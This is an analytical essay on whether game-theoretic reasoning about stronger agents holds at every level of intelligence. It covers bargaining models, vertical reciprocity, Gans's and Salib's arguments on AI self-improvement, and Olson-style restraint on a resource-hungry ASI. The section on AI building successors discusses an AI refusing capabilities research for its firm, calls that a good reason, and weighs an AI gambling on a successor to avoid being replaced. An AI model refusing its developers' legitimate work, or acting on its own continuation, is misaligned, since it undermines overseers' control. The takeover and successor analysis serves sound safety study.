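# Whether Strategic Reasoning About Stronger Agents Changes Across Levels of Intelligence

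## What it means for an agent to be stronger and for a strategic situation to stay the same

An agent that has to deal with a more capable one can cooperate with it, resist it, threaten it or submit. Small states face this choice with large ones, and small firms face it with monopolists. Writers on artificial intelligence ask how humans should make this choice with artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Some add that an ASI may itself meet something stronger, such as a rival AI or an alien civilization, and would then be in roughly the position humans are in now. The question is whether the weaker side should reason the same way at every level of intelligence, or whether the right reasoning changes as the agents become more capable or the gap between them widens.

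Capability, in this debate, means how well an agent can achieve its aims across many situations, whether through reasoning, speed, knowledge or resources. The capability gap is the difference in capability between two agents in the same interaction. A scale-invariant argument is one about how to treat stronger or weaker agents that its author intends to hold at every level of capability. Scale here means level of capability, not group size. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) correctly observe in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that problems of cooperation arise between persons, organizations and states alike, though a state does not differ from a person simply by being more intelligent.

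### The basic terms

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player can be anything that consistently acts as if it prefers some outcomes to others, such as "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country" (*Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes a small game that introduces most of the vocabulary. An ASI wants zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, the humans can let the theft go or take on the burden of punishing it. A strategy is a complete plan that covers every situation where a player might have to act, so "punish any theft" is a strategy even if no theft ever happens. A payoff is a number that records how much a player wants an outcome. The paper uses letters for the payoffs, but this example uses numbers. Trade gives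 each side 2, an unpunished theft gives the ASI 3 and the humans −2, and a punished theft gives the ASI −1. The humans get −1 from punishing a theft if the burden is small and −3 if it is large.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Against humans who will punish theft, the ASI's best response is to trade, since 2 beats −1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. When punishing a theft would give the humans −3 and doing nothing would give them −2, "trade" together with "punish any theft" is still a Nash equilibrium, but the threat is empty because the humans would do nothing if the ASI stole. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring strategies to remain best responses from every point where a player might have to move, including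 points that play never reaches. Backward induction finds one in a game like this by starting from the last move and working towards the first. If punishing is worse for the humans than doing nothing, they would let a theft go, so the ASI steals. If punishing is better for them, they would retaliate, so an equally intelligent ASI trades.

The humans in the dear case would do better if they could commit to punishing theft, which means binding themselves to it in a way the ASI can rely on. A device that punished theft automatically, and that the ASI knew about, would make the threat believable again and bring back trade. The standard illustration of commitment is the game of Chicken, for which *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives payoffs. Two drivers head toward each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If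 they crash, each loses 10. When one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other's best option is to swerve, but if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Bargaining also requires the notion of a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the two reach no agreement. Each side's part of it is called its outside option. A tenant with a second flat lined up has a better outside option than one who would have to sleep in the car, and can hold out for a lower rent. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers settle on the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Under this rule, two people who divide 100 dollars, and get nothing if they fail to agree, take 50 each. If one of them would get 20 dollars without an agreement, that person's share rises to 60. Nash derived the rule from four requirements.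 The agreement must waste nothing, treat bargainers in identical positions identically, stay the same when options the two would not have chosen are removed, and not depend on the units in which either side's payoff is expressed. Mohseni (2026) stresses in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that the disagreement point need not be what each side had before the two met, because a breakdown can leave a party worse off than if it had never met the other.

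### Where capability enters a game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* defines a game in strategic form as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a payoff to every combination of actions. This definition does not include the players' intelligence. Game theorists use the word for a threshold that every player meets. Myerson (1992), in *Value of Game Theory*, calls players intelligent when each knows at least as much about the game as the social scientist studying it, so a player who knows vastly more counts the same as one who barely qualifies. This condition can fail when the gap between players is wide. If an ASI has moves available that neither the humans nor the analyst has thought of, the humans do not meet Myerson's condition, and the game the analyst has modeled differs from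 the one being played.

Greater capability therefore matters only where it changes something the theory represents or where the theory's idealizations do not hold. There are five such cases.

The simplest way for an agent to be stronger is to have more actions available. Thompson's ASI, for example, can steal what a weaker machine might have to buy. But having more actions is not always an advantage. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly removes the steering wheel can win because the other driver knows they can no longer swerve.

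Information can also change a strategic situation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while a pursuer waits at one of them, and neither knows the other's choice. Each tries to outguess the other, but neither has a choice that is sure to work. If the pursuer has a drone that shows which bridge the fugitive is walking towards, and is fast enough to get there in time, the pursuer will catch the fugitive, even though the fugitive reasons as well as before.

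Capability can also change an agent's outside options, by letting it do without the other side or win a fight against it with fewer losses. It can change the agent's ability to commit, too. Clifton expects machine intelligence to bring qualitative changes here, because AI systems may become able to make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model other agents far better than people can.

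The last place where agents can differ in strength is in the limits on their reasoning. Backward induction assumes that players use everything they know, and the *Game Theory* entry warns against confusing rationality in this sense with computing power, or with the time and energy to use it. In chess, both players see the whole board and the game is finite, so ideal players could in principle use backward induction to work out the result before the first move. A grandmaster and a beginner differ only in how far each falls short of this ideal, which the standard theory leaves out. Models of repeated games that penalize memory or complexity account for some of these limits.

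At the far end, a gap can dissolve the game altogether. Someone who kicks a rock down a hill, in another of the encyclopedia's comparisons, need only consider its weight and the slope, while someone who wants to kick a person down the hill has to reckon with what that person expects and will do about it. If a stronger agent's best action is the same whatever the weaker one does, then the weaker one is, for the stronger one's purposes, a rock. This does not take superhuman powers. A monopolist with thousands of small customers already sets its price in this way, since no single customer buys enough to have any leverage. (Leverage is what the weaker side can withhold from the stronger, or the cost it can impose on it.)

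### Invariance to level and invariance to gap

The claim that the strategic situation is the same at every level of intelligence can mean two things, which people in the debate often confuse. Invariance to level means that the situation stays the same when both agents become more capable and the gap between them does not change. Someone who argues that an ASI facing a stronger ASI is in the position humans are in today relies on this claim. Invariance to gap means that the situation stays the same when the gap widens. Someone who argues that humans can deal with an ASI much as a small firm deals with a large one relies on this second claim.

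A bargaining game shows that these can differ. A weaker and a stronger agent must divide 100 units of energy, and each can turn one unit of energy into one unit of whatever it values. If they fail to agree, they fight, which uses up most of the energy and leaves 10 units for the weaker agent and 30 for the stronger. If x is the weaker agent's share under an agreement, its gain over fighting is x − 10, and the stronger agent's gain is (100 − x) − 30 = 70 − x. The product (x − 10)(70 − x) is largest at x = 40, so the weaker agent gets 40 units and the stronger agent gets 60.

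If the stronger agent becomes ten times as productive, each unit of energy yields ten units of what it wants. Its gain from any agreement grows tenfold, and so does its outside option, from 30 to 300. The product becomes 10(x − 10)(70 − x), which is ten times as large for every x and still peaks at 40. If the weaker agent also becomes ten times as productive, the product grows tenfold again and the peak does not move. Both agents are now ten times as capable, with the same ratio between them, and they divide the energy as before. Invariance to level therefore holds in this game, provided the gap is measured as a ratio and not an absolute difference.

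Starting again from the original values, we raise only the stronger agent's outside option, from 30 to 70. This could happen if the agent learned to win fights with less destruction. The product becomes (x − 10)(30 − x), and the weaker side's share drops to 20, so invariance to gap fails.

| Change from the starting case | Product to maximize | Weaker side's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | (x − 10)(70 − x) | 40 |
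| Both sides ten times as productive, in agreement and in conflict | 100(x − 10)(70 − x) | 40 |
| Stronger side alone ten times as productive, in agreement and in conflict | 10(x − 10)(70 − x) | 40 |
| Stronger side's outside option rises from 30 to 70 | (x − 10)(30 − x) | 20 |
| Stronger side ten times as productive, but only under an agreement | 10(x − 10)(97 − x) | 53.5 |

In each of the last three rows the stronger agent has pulled further ahead, but the weaker agent's share stays the same in the first, halves in the second and grows in the third. It grows in the third because the stronger agent's new powers depend on the weaker one's cooperation, so the stronger agent has more to lose from a breakdown and concedes more to avoid one. The effect of a wider gap therefore depends on which of the five routes produced it. Similarly, in Mohseni's model of humans and AI, whether exchange can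 benefit both sides depends on the AI's independence from human labor but not on its output per unit of resources.

The result in the third row follows partly from the choice of Nash's rule, which is designed so that the units of payoff don't matter. Under that rule, "ten times the payoff" is only a change of units. A rule that compares the two sides' gains directly gives a different answer. Under the economist Ehud Kalai's egalitarian solution, which equalizes the gains, the weaker agent would get about 64.5 units, because the more productive side needs less energy to gain as much.

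Invariance to level can also fail, even when neither agent gains on the other in productivity. Suppose both agents grow more capable at the same rate, and their weapons improve until a fight would leave neither with anything. Both outside options then fall to zero, and the split moves to 50–50. Clifton expects the losses from failed bargaining to grow, perhaps massively, with the agents' capabilities. If so, higher levels will differ from lower ones in more than scale.

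### Superrationality

Superrationality is a way of reasoning about other agents that requires neither leverage nor commitment. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term for choosing on the assumption that agents who reason as you do will reach the same choice. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, without contact, to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 dollars; if both defect, each gets 1; if they differ, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

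Suppose, however, that the two players are identical reasoners. They will then make the same choice, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly will get the same answer. Each will earn 3 dollars if both cooperate or 1 dollar if both defect, so a player who sees this cooperates. Hofstadter claimed that the same reasoning produces both choices, not that one choice causes the other. The usual reply is that the other player's choice is fixed independently of one's own, and that defecting always pays more against a fixed choice. When Hofstadter put a version of the game to twenty friends, whom he had described to one another as very bright, fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned 43 dollars each and the cooperators 15.

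Superrationality applies only when players recognize that their positions are symmetric and that the others are equally able. Two ASIs could meet that condition as well as two people could, so the argument plausibly stays the same across levels of intelligence. A human and an ASI do not obviously meet it, and theorists have not agreed on a version for games in which the players' positions differ.

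Hofstadter also describes a game, devised by the mathematician Bob Wolf, in which players might do worse if all of them were more intelligent. Twenty people each have a button, and anyone who pushes it gets 100 dollars. If nobody pushes, everyone gets 1,000 dollars, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Even a faint worry that somebody might push is a reason to push. Each player can see that the others may have the same worry, which makes the worry grow, and it grows faster among more intelligent players. Hofstadter guessed that a group of slower thinkers would be more likely to collect the 1,000 dollars. If he is right, the outcome may depend on the players' level of intelligence even when the payoffs and the equality between players stay the same.

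### The positions

Some writers argue that every agent, however strong, must consider that a stronger one may exist, and that this gives all agents the same reason to treat weaker ones well. They propose vertical reciprocity, the rule that an agent should treat weaker agents well so that stronger agents following the same rule will treat it well. Thompson is hopeful for a different reason, arguing that ordinary incentives, such as competition from rivals and a stake in what the weaker side will produce later, can restrain even an ASI that cares nothing for humans.

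Mohseni argues that human leverage runs out as AI grows more capable, and that from then on humans do well only if the AI cares about them. If this is right, invariance to gap fails, but invariance to level could still hold, because an ASI facing something far stronger might lack leverage just as humans facing an ASI would. Others argue that when the gap is wide enough, the weaker side can no longer predict the stronger one or check its promises, so it has no sound basis for choosing a strategy.

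## The argument that every agent faces the same problem because a stronger one may exist

### The Melians' warning

In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet to Melos, a small Aegean island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta, and demanded that it submit or be destroyed. Thucydides presents the negotiation as a dialogue in book 5 of the *History of the Peloponnesian War*. The Athenians begin by ruling out appeals to justice, which they say matters only between equals, while the strong do what they can and the weak must accept it (chapter 89). The Melians therefore appeal to Athens' own interest (chapter 90). They argue that everyone benefits from a custom that lets people in danger plead for fair treatment, and that Athens benefits more than most because, if it ever fell, its enemies would take terrible revenge and make an example of it.

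The Athenians reply that the end of their empire does not frighten them (chapter 91). They say that a ruling power like Sparta is not so harsh to those it defeats, and that the serious danger is a revolt by their own subjects. They later add that those subjects would see friendship with Melos as a sign of weakness. In effect, they accept that a stronger power may come, but expect it to treat them tolerably whatever they do to the Melians.

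Melos refused to submit. The Athenians besieged the town, killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children. About ten years later the Spartans destroyed the Athenian fleet. Xenophon writes that nobody in Athens slept that night, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece in the Persian wars. The Melians were right that Athens might fall, though the Athenians had correctly predicted how Sparta would treat a defeated Athens. A stronger power did judge Athens on its record, but it gave more weight to the Persian wars than to the treatment of Melos.

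### Vertical reciprocity as a rule for every level

Modern supporters of vertical reciprocity want agents to decide in advance to judge other agents by how they have treated those weaker than themselves. An agent that preys on weaker ones forfeits its own claim to good treatment. Some supporters call this "scale-free" cooperation because the rule is the same at every level of intelligence.

Proponents argue that because the universe is almost 14 billion years old, even an AI far stronger than anything else on Earth cannot rule out meeting something older or faster-growing, and it could lose everything in one such meeting. Some add that it also cannot be sure it is not in a simulation run by something stronger. Agents can also work out the rule without any contact, much as Hofstadter's superrational players make the same choice without talking, so two civilizations that have never heard of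 each other could both be following it when they meet.

One objection is that an ASI could join an alliance open only to agents above some level of power, which would exclude humans. Supporters reply that wherever the ASI sets the cutoff, a stronger agent can set a higher one that excludes the ASI. Each agent would most like a cutoff exactly at its own level, because every stronger agent would then have to protect it, and it could treat weaker agents as it liked. But if all agents reason this way, each excludes every agent weaker than itself, and the alliance protects nobody. Only a rule without a cutoff covers every agent that might propose it.

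This reply is most convincing if capability varies smoothly, with no natural place for a cutoff. If there is a wide gap, agents above it might all accept a cutoff there, because none of them is close enough to worry about its exact position. Many human societies do something similar when they extend basic rights to all people, including the least able, but few of those rights to cattle. An ASI could likewise set the cutoff at the ability to travel between stars.

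### A chain of civilizations

A simple model makes the argument more exact. Civilization 2 discovers civilization 1, which is too weak to retaliate. If civilization 2 exploits civilization 1, it gets a payoff of 3 and civilization 1 gets 0. If it spares civilization 1, each gets 2. Later, a stronger civilization 3 may discover civilization 2 and face the same choice, and so on up the chain. At every step, the probability that a stronger civilization will come along is p.

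Each civilization faces the same payoffs, so the model assumes, rather than demonstrates, that the strategic problem is the same at every level. Widening the gap between the stronger and weaker sides also makes no difference in the model, because the weaker side already has no leverage.

In one equilibrium, every civilization is selfish. If every later civilization will exploit its predecessor regardless of what that predecessor did, sparing the weak brings no reward, so exploiting them, with a payoff of 3, is better than sparing them, with a payoff of 2. This holds at every point in the chain, whatever happened before, so the equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

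The other is conditional restraint, but its rule needs careful wording. The simplest version is to spare those who spared their predecessors and exploit those who did not. Suppose civilization 4 has exploited civilization 3 for no good reason. Civilization 5 is supposed to punish 4 by exploiting it, but civilization 6 would then see that 5 had exploited its predecessor and would exploit 5 in turn. Punishing gets civilization 5 a total of 3, while forgiving gets it 2 now and an expected 2p later, so it does better to forgive if p is above one half. Civilization 4 can foresee this, so the threat of punishment is empty, as it is when humans would lose too much by punishing a theft of zinc.

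The rule therefore has to separate punishment from unprovoked exploitation. A civilization is in good standing unless it has exploited a predecessor that was in good standing. Civilization 1 had no predecessor to exploit, so it starts in good standing. The rule is to spare predecessors in good standing and exploit all others. The table gives a civilization's total expected payoff from each choice.

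| What later civilizations do | Exploit the weaker side | Spare the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit everyone | 3 | 2 |
| Follow the rule; the weaker side is in good standing | 3 | 2 + 2p |
| Follow the rule; the weaker side is in bad standing | 3 + 2p | 2 + 2p |

When p is above one half, sparing is the better choice in the second row and exploiting is the better choice in the third. No civilization gains by departing from the rule at any point, even after others have broken it, so conditional restraint is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If a stronger civilization is almost certain to come, each civilization in the middle of the chain gets close to 4 under restraint and 3 under selfishness. (This reasoning fails for a civilization that knows it is the strongest, and perhaps for those below it too.)

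The argument up to this point is a proof. Supporters then predict that real agents will end up in the better equilibrium, citing theories of reputation and learning in which agents adapt once enough others have changed their behavior. But those theories equally allow agents to become more selfish. Let q be the probability that the next civilization follows the rule rather than exploiting everyone. Sparing the weak is then the better choice only if 2 + 2pq is greater than 3, so pq must be above one half. If p is 0.9, q has to be above about 0.56. A civilization that expects a lower q will exploit its predecessor, and others that learn from its example will expect even less restraint. The model does not set the starting value of q. A civilization that has met only weaker ones has little evidence about it, and although the rule's benefit to everyone is a reason to hope that others follow it,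 it is only weak evidence that they do.

The model also has equilibria with a cutoff. If every civilization expects the rule to protect only those numbered 100 and above, civilization 100 can exploit 99 without losing its standing, 101 spares 100, and nobody gains by behaving differently. If civilization 150 tried to raise the cutoff to its own level by exploiting 149, civilization 151 would punish it. The model therefore supports an exclusive alliance as well as a universal one, and the claim that cutoffs are unstable is another prediction about which rule agents will settle on.

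Standing also requires a reliable record of past conduct. Before civilization 6 can judge 5 for exploiting 4, it has to know how 4 treated 3, and perhaps how 3 treated 2. An exploiter can claim that its victim deserved it, and may have destroyed the evidence along with the victim. Supporters accept that the alliance would need good investigators and ways to prove what happened.

The rule's appeal also depends on how much an agent loses through restraint. If sparing the weak means giving up c and being spared is worth b, restraint is worthwhile when pqb is greater than c. Supporters argue that c could be tiny. An ASI could leave humans a planet and lose almost nothing, so even a small chance of meeting a stronger agent that follows the rule might be enough. But under the same rule, that stronger agent would have to leave the ASI only a similarly small reserve. An agent with diminishing returns,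 which values each further unit of resources less than the one before, can still benefit, since the last planet it keeps is worth far more to it than one it gives up out of millions. An agent with an insatiable goal, for which further resources never lose their value, may value the two planets equally. Then b equals c, and the agent expects to lose by restraint unless p and q are both 1. The model's payoffs, in which restraint takes 1 from the strong agent and gives 2 to the weak one, already assume something like diminishing returns.

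### An AI that could build its own successor

An AI might itself build the stronger agent. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, and Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes several companies that are pursuing it. An AI that could start the process would have to decide, as its human makers did, whether to build a more intelligent agent. Its makers had trouble with alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* (FOOM is slang for runaway self-improvement) points out that the usual arguments for why alignment is hard do not depend on how intelligent the builder is, so they should worry a future AI too. *If Alignment is Hard, then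 so is Self-Improvement* concludes that a misaligned AI could not improve itself rapidly unless it could solve alignment.

The economist Joshua Gans (2017) built a formal model of this hesitation in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. The model starts from a "jungle" economy, where any agent can take everything that a weaker one owns. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips enters the jungle with no power. If it can spend resources on becoming more powerful, and each step gains it more resources than it uses, it continues until it has taken everything. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a paperclip maximizer that consumes the world.

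Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in gaining power. To gain power, the paperclip AI would thus have to switch on an agent that has a different goal and will soon be stronger. That agent would take the paperclip AI's resources and paperclip production would fall to zero, so the paperclip AI leaves it switched off. It still employs research AIs, which can find better ways of making paperclips but lack the power to take its resources. Under these assumptions, a paperclip AI is not a threat to the humans who build it.

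The argument depends on both assumptions. Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give its offspring the goal of handing over whatever it seizes, and answers that the offspring could never be certain it had finished. It would keep gathering power in case it needed more, leaving less for paperclips. But if an AI could grow stronger without creating a separate agent, and keep its goals as it did so, the danger to humans would return. Gans leaves open whether this is possible. Thompson avoids the issue by assuming an ASI strong enough to control any AIs it employs.

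The paperclip AI holds back because some paperclips are better than none, so the argument also assumes that holding back would let it make some. In a jungle economy, however, humans could take everything from an AI with no power, so it could count on making paperclips only if they chose to leave it something. An AI that expected humans to take its resources anyway would lose little by taking the risk.

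Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI would have reason to hesitate before improving itself, and he does so without Gans's assumptions. He applies the standard case for fearing advanced AI to an AI that could create a more capable successor. High capability is compatible with almost any goal, so the successor may want something different from its maker. Whatever it wants, it will find resources and self-preservation useful. Alignment is also hard for an AI for many of the same reasons that it is hard for people. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues instead that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with nearly any aim.

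The disagreement is partly about how much an AI would gain from a stronger successor and how likely that successor is to share its goals. Suppose an AI achieves 1 unit of what it wants if it stays as it is, G units if it builds a successor that shares its goals, and nothing if the successor's goals differ. It should build when the chance that the successor shares its goals is greater than 1/G. If G is 10, a chance of just over one in ten is enough. An AI that wants a single factory to run reliably gains little from a stronger successor, so its G is close to 1 and it has good reason to wait. A paperclip maximizer might expect a successor to turn whole planets into paperclips, which makes G enormous, so even a very small chance would be enough. This standard example of a dangerous AI would then be among the least likely to hesitate, unless it were as certain as Gans that the successor would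 turn against it.

An AI's prospects without a successor matter just as much. David Manheim's forum post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* (2025), written largely for AI systems to read, argues that models that help with such research are building their replacements rather than improving themselves, and that their firm will discard them as soon as it moves on. This is a good reason for a model not to help its firm, but if the firm will replace it anyway, waiting gains it almost nothing, and it may do better to gamble on a successor of its own. One reply to the post similarly suggests that early AIs may be treated so badly that they prefer to take the chance.

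### Whether AIs would act on the argument

Salib distinguishes between an AI's ability to improve itself, to recognize the danger of doing so, and to align the improved version. Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires these abilities. An AI that could improve itself before it recognized the danger would do so, at least for a time, and one that could already align its successors would have nothing to fear from improving itself. Salib thinks that recognizing the danger will come first, because most people can follow the argument, far fewer can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would then wait to improve itself until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

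Progress has not leveled off. Salib noted that GPT-4 could already explain the risk, including the risk to AIs, and Conitzer observes that AI now does enough of the work of creating new models to speed it up considerably. Conitzer also asked an AI, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, and when asked for improvements, it began testing many. The new model was much weaker than the AI that built it and posed no threat, so this was a mild test of willingness. An AI may also be able to explain a danger without acting on it. Salib's argument concerns agents that pursue their own goals and can decline a task, whereas present systems work mostly on tasks that people set.

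Manheim concedes that developers could also select against reluctance by retraining a model that refuses until they get one that complies, and that they may punish refusals. One willing AI among many reluctant ones could be enough. A commenter on the post reports a tabletop role-playing exercise in which misaligned AIs declined to improve themselves because they doubted that they could control the result. People who play the part of an AI evidently find the argument natural, but this is weak evidence of what an AI would do.

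Even AIs that wanted to wait might race one another. In Conitzer's game, this depends on the size of the risk and on whether separate projects add to it. Each of two parties decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of r to both. If the damage from two projects adds up and r is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both parties start and get −1/2 each, though they would each get 0 if neither started. If r is instead 3/2, even a purely self-interested party does better by not starting.

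The result changes if a second project adds no further risk, perhaps because any such project would end in disaster or none would. With r at 3/2, both parties get 0 if neither starts and −1/2 if both do. A party that holds back while the other starts gets −3/2, since it bears the damage without the benefit. It is then an equilibrium for both to hold back, and also for both to start. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which the better outcome requires each player to trust the other to choose it. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in a house that may be highly flammable. Neither would light candles if the other did not, but once one does, the other's candles add no risk.

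Conitzer has companies and countries in mind, but two AIs that were each able to build a successor could face the same payoffs. The chain of civilizations also has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the payoffs don't guarantee the good one. Salib is optimistic that AIs would coordinate better than people, because they might show each other their code, identical copies could predict one another, and there would be very few of them at first. But a commenter on Manheim's post expects each AI to reason that a rival company's AI will go ahead anyway, and to face pressure to believe that its own alignment methods are good enough. Another commenter replies that humans race partly because they disagree about whether the danger is real, and that more capable AIs should be better at settling such questions. If so, greater capability would make coordination easier even if the payoffs stayed the same.

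### Copies, editable goals and better understanding

The comparison so far has treated an AI much like a human developer, but an AI may be able to copy itself, change its own goals and inspect its successor. Any of these abilities could let it avoid the problem.

Copying itself may be the simplest way for an AI to avoid the problem. A million exact copies could do far more than one AI, and none of them would need training that might change its goals. Salib replies that large groups, such as governments and companies, often behave in ways their members do not want, and that copies may become rivals. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, a copy will want the same for itself and compete for the metal. Salib expects such self-centered goals to be common, because training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself. Yet he also argues that AIs often learn goals that differ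 from what their training rewards. An AI that wanted more metal bent, no matter by whom, could treat its copies as allies. Copying therefore weakens the case for hesitation considerably, though how much an AI can achieve this way depends on whether more copies can substitute for a more capable AI.

Faster hardware is another low-risk option. Salib thinks humans would probably notice an AI building a chip factory, and that a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities, much as a human mind running thousands of times faster might lose interest in the slow world. Neither objection would apply well to a modest increase.

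Editable goals would help only if the AI knew what its goals were. An AI may be able to find the objective used in its training and give its successor the same one, but the successor could still learn to want something else. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use, because it had learned to value the keys. An AI that bends wire into paperclips might likewise value the bending, and then build a successor that finds casting more efficient and devotes every resource to casting. An AI's learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, and it may be no better at reading them than its makers are.

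This obstacle would largely disappear if an AI learned to write its real goals into its successor. The AI would then have less reason to change its own goals to suit the successor, since a future that served other goals would be worse by its present standards. Small changes could still be worthwhile. For example, an AI that wanted to bend metal itself might agree to count metal bent by its successor if that meant a thousand times as much bent metal. A commenter on Manheim's post similarly argues that an AI hoping to take over the world might accept a fair amount of change in its values. The commenter also notes that the methods that created the AI already produce minds like its own, so it may only need to vary those methods slightly. Human developers have never had that advantage, since no known training method produces a human mind.

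The most serious challenge to the argument is that an agent may be able to understand the other agent better than the argument assumes. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* compares building a successor to cooperating with a stranger, because both require an agent to rely on another that is too complex for it to understand fully. A commenter objects that a stranger can fake its source code, while an AI can run its successor in a simulated world and examine its inner workings before releasing it. The two versions of the argument for invariance therefore differ, since an ASI can inspect a successor it is building but not a civilization it has never met.

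Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits what such inspection can prove. Suppose an AI will switch on a successor only after proving that it is safe, and the successor will act on what it can prove. The AI then needs a guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. The theorem implies that a consistent system of reasoning cannot give this guarantee in general for a system as strong as itself. Each successor would therefore have to reason in a weaker system than the AI that approved it. This obstacle is the same at every level of intelligence, but it applies to agents that insist on proof, and an AI could act on strong evidence instead, as human engineers do. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports formal results on goal preservation for idealized agents, but describes it as an open question how these requirements hold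 up when systems based on language models repeatedly revise their own methods of improvement.

An AI that relied on evidence could also move in small steps. If each step carried a 1 percent risk of losing its goals, they would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 steps. An AI whose goal had diminishing returns might stop long before that. One with an insatiable goal would continue as long as each step increased what it could achieve by more than about 1 percent. Keeping a backup would not help much, because a successor whose goals had changed would not want to restore the old version.

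Whether the problem recurs at every level then depends on how much harder alignment gets as agents get stronger. If successors become harder to understand as fast as their makers become better at understanding them, each generation has the same reasons to hesitate as the last. But if some method works for successors of any strength, the first AI to find it no longer has those reasons. A commenter on Manheim's post suggests that an AI only slightly more intelligent than humans might find such a method. That AI could then pass on its own goals, and if they were not human goals, people who had counted on its caution would lose that protection.

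## The argument that ordinary incentives bind any strong agent

An AI that had solved alignment would have one less reason for caution, but it would still need resources. Some economists and lawyers think this need could be enough to restrain it. Kings, feudal lords and bandits were often far stronger than the people they lived off, and economists have studied when they plundered and when they held back. On this view, an ASI is another strong party whose aims require many resources, and whether it plunders depends on whether it would gain more that way than by holding back.

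### Four restraints on a superintelligent thief

Thompson starts from the zinc game, in which a believable threat of punishment gets the ASI to trade, then weakens the humans' position step by step. The punishment might be a fine, a cap on electricity or computing power, or the loss of a bond the ASI had posted. All of these require humans to stay strong enough to impose them. In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya argues that people cannot indefinitely keep power over systems that are faster and more intelligent than they are.

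Thompson's second case therefore drops punishment and adds competition. Equally strong ASIs control neighboring territories, and humans can move part of their zinc production from one to another. The local ASI can steal everything, or it can skim, taking little enough that people stay. It never trades, because taking zinc uses fewer resources than buying it. Let S be what it gets in the period when it steals everything, s what it gets in each later period once people have left, and T what it gets per period from skimming, with S > T > s. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value to the ASI today of one unit received next period. Skimming is at least as good as stealing everything when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the ASI skims when δ is at least 0.5.

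Leaving for a rival helps people only if the rival would take less from them than the local thief would. Thompson suggests that the rival might want less zinc or be more benevolent. The argument also assumes that an ASI too strong to punish cannot stop people from leaving.

In the third case there is nowhere to go, and Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson's contrast between roving bandits and a stationary one in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). When many bandits raid the same people, nobody has a reason to produce much, and soon there is little left to steal. A bandit who settles down and monopolizes theft does better by taking a regular share as tax, because a more productive population yields more. Olson called this stake in the population's output an encompassing interest. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) formalizes the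 argument, with the same interest leading the ruler to pay for public goods.

Suppose, for example, that people taxed at a rate t produce 100(1 − t) units. The ruler's revenue, 100t(1 − t), is highest at a rate of 50 percent, which leaves the ruler and the subjects 25 units each. Since the ruler gets half of any extra output, it gains by building a road that costs 1 unit and adds more than 2.

Thompson's monopolist ASI faces the same inequality as before, with taxing in place of skimming. Income after a theft is now low because people who have lost everything stop producing a surplus. Thompson expects an ASI to have a high δ, since it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But Olson tied restraint to how long a ruler expects to stay in power. An autocrat who expects to fall soon confiscates any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield before then. An ASI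 that could run forever might still expect a rival, or its own successor, to displace it within a year.

Both cases also depend on s being low, meaning that the ASI needs people to make the zinc. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage: even an ASI that is better at mining may prefer to spend its processing power on interstellar engineering and leave the mining to humans. But if the ASI could run the seized mines with cheap machines, and this raised s from 2 to 5, it would hold back only if its δ were at least 0.8. If s rose above 6, it would steal however patient it was, and greater patience would make theft more attractive because theft would bring a higher income in every later period.

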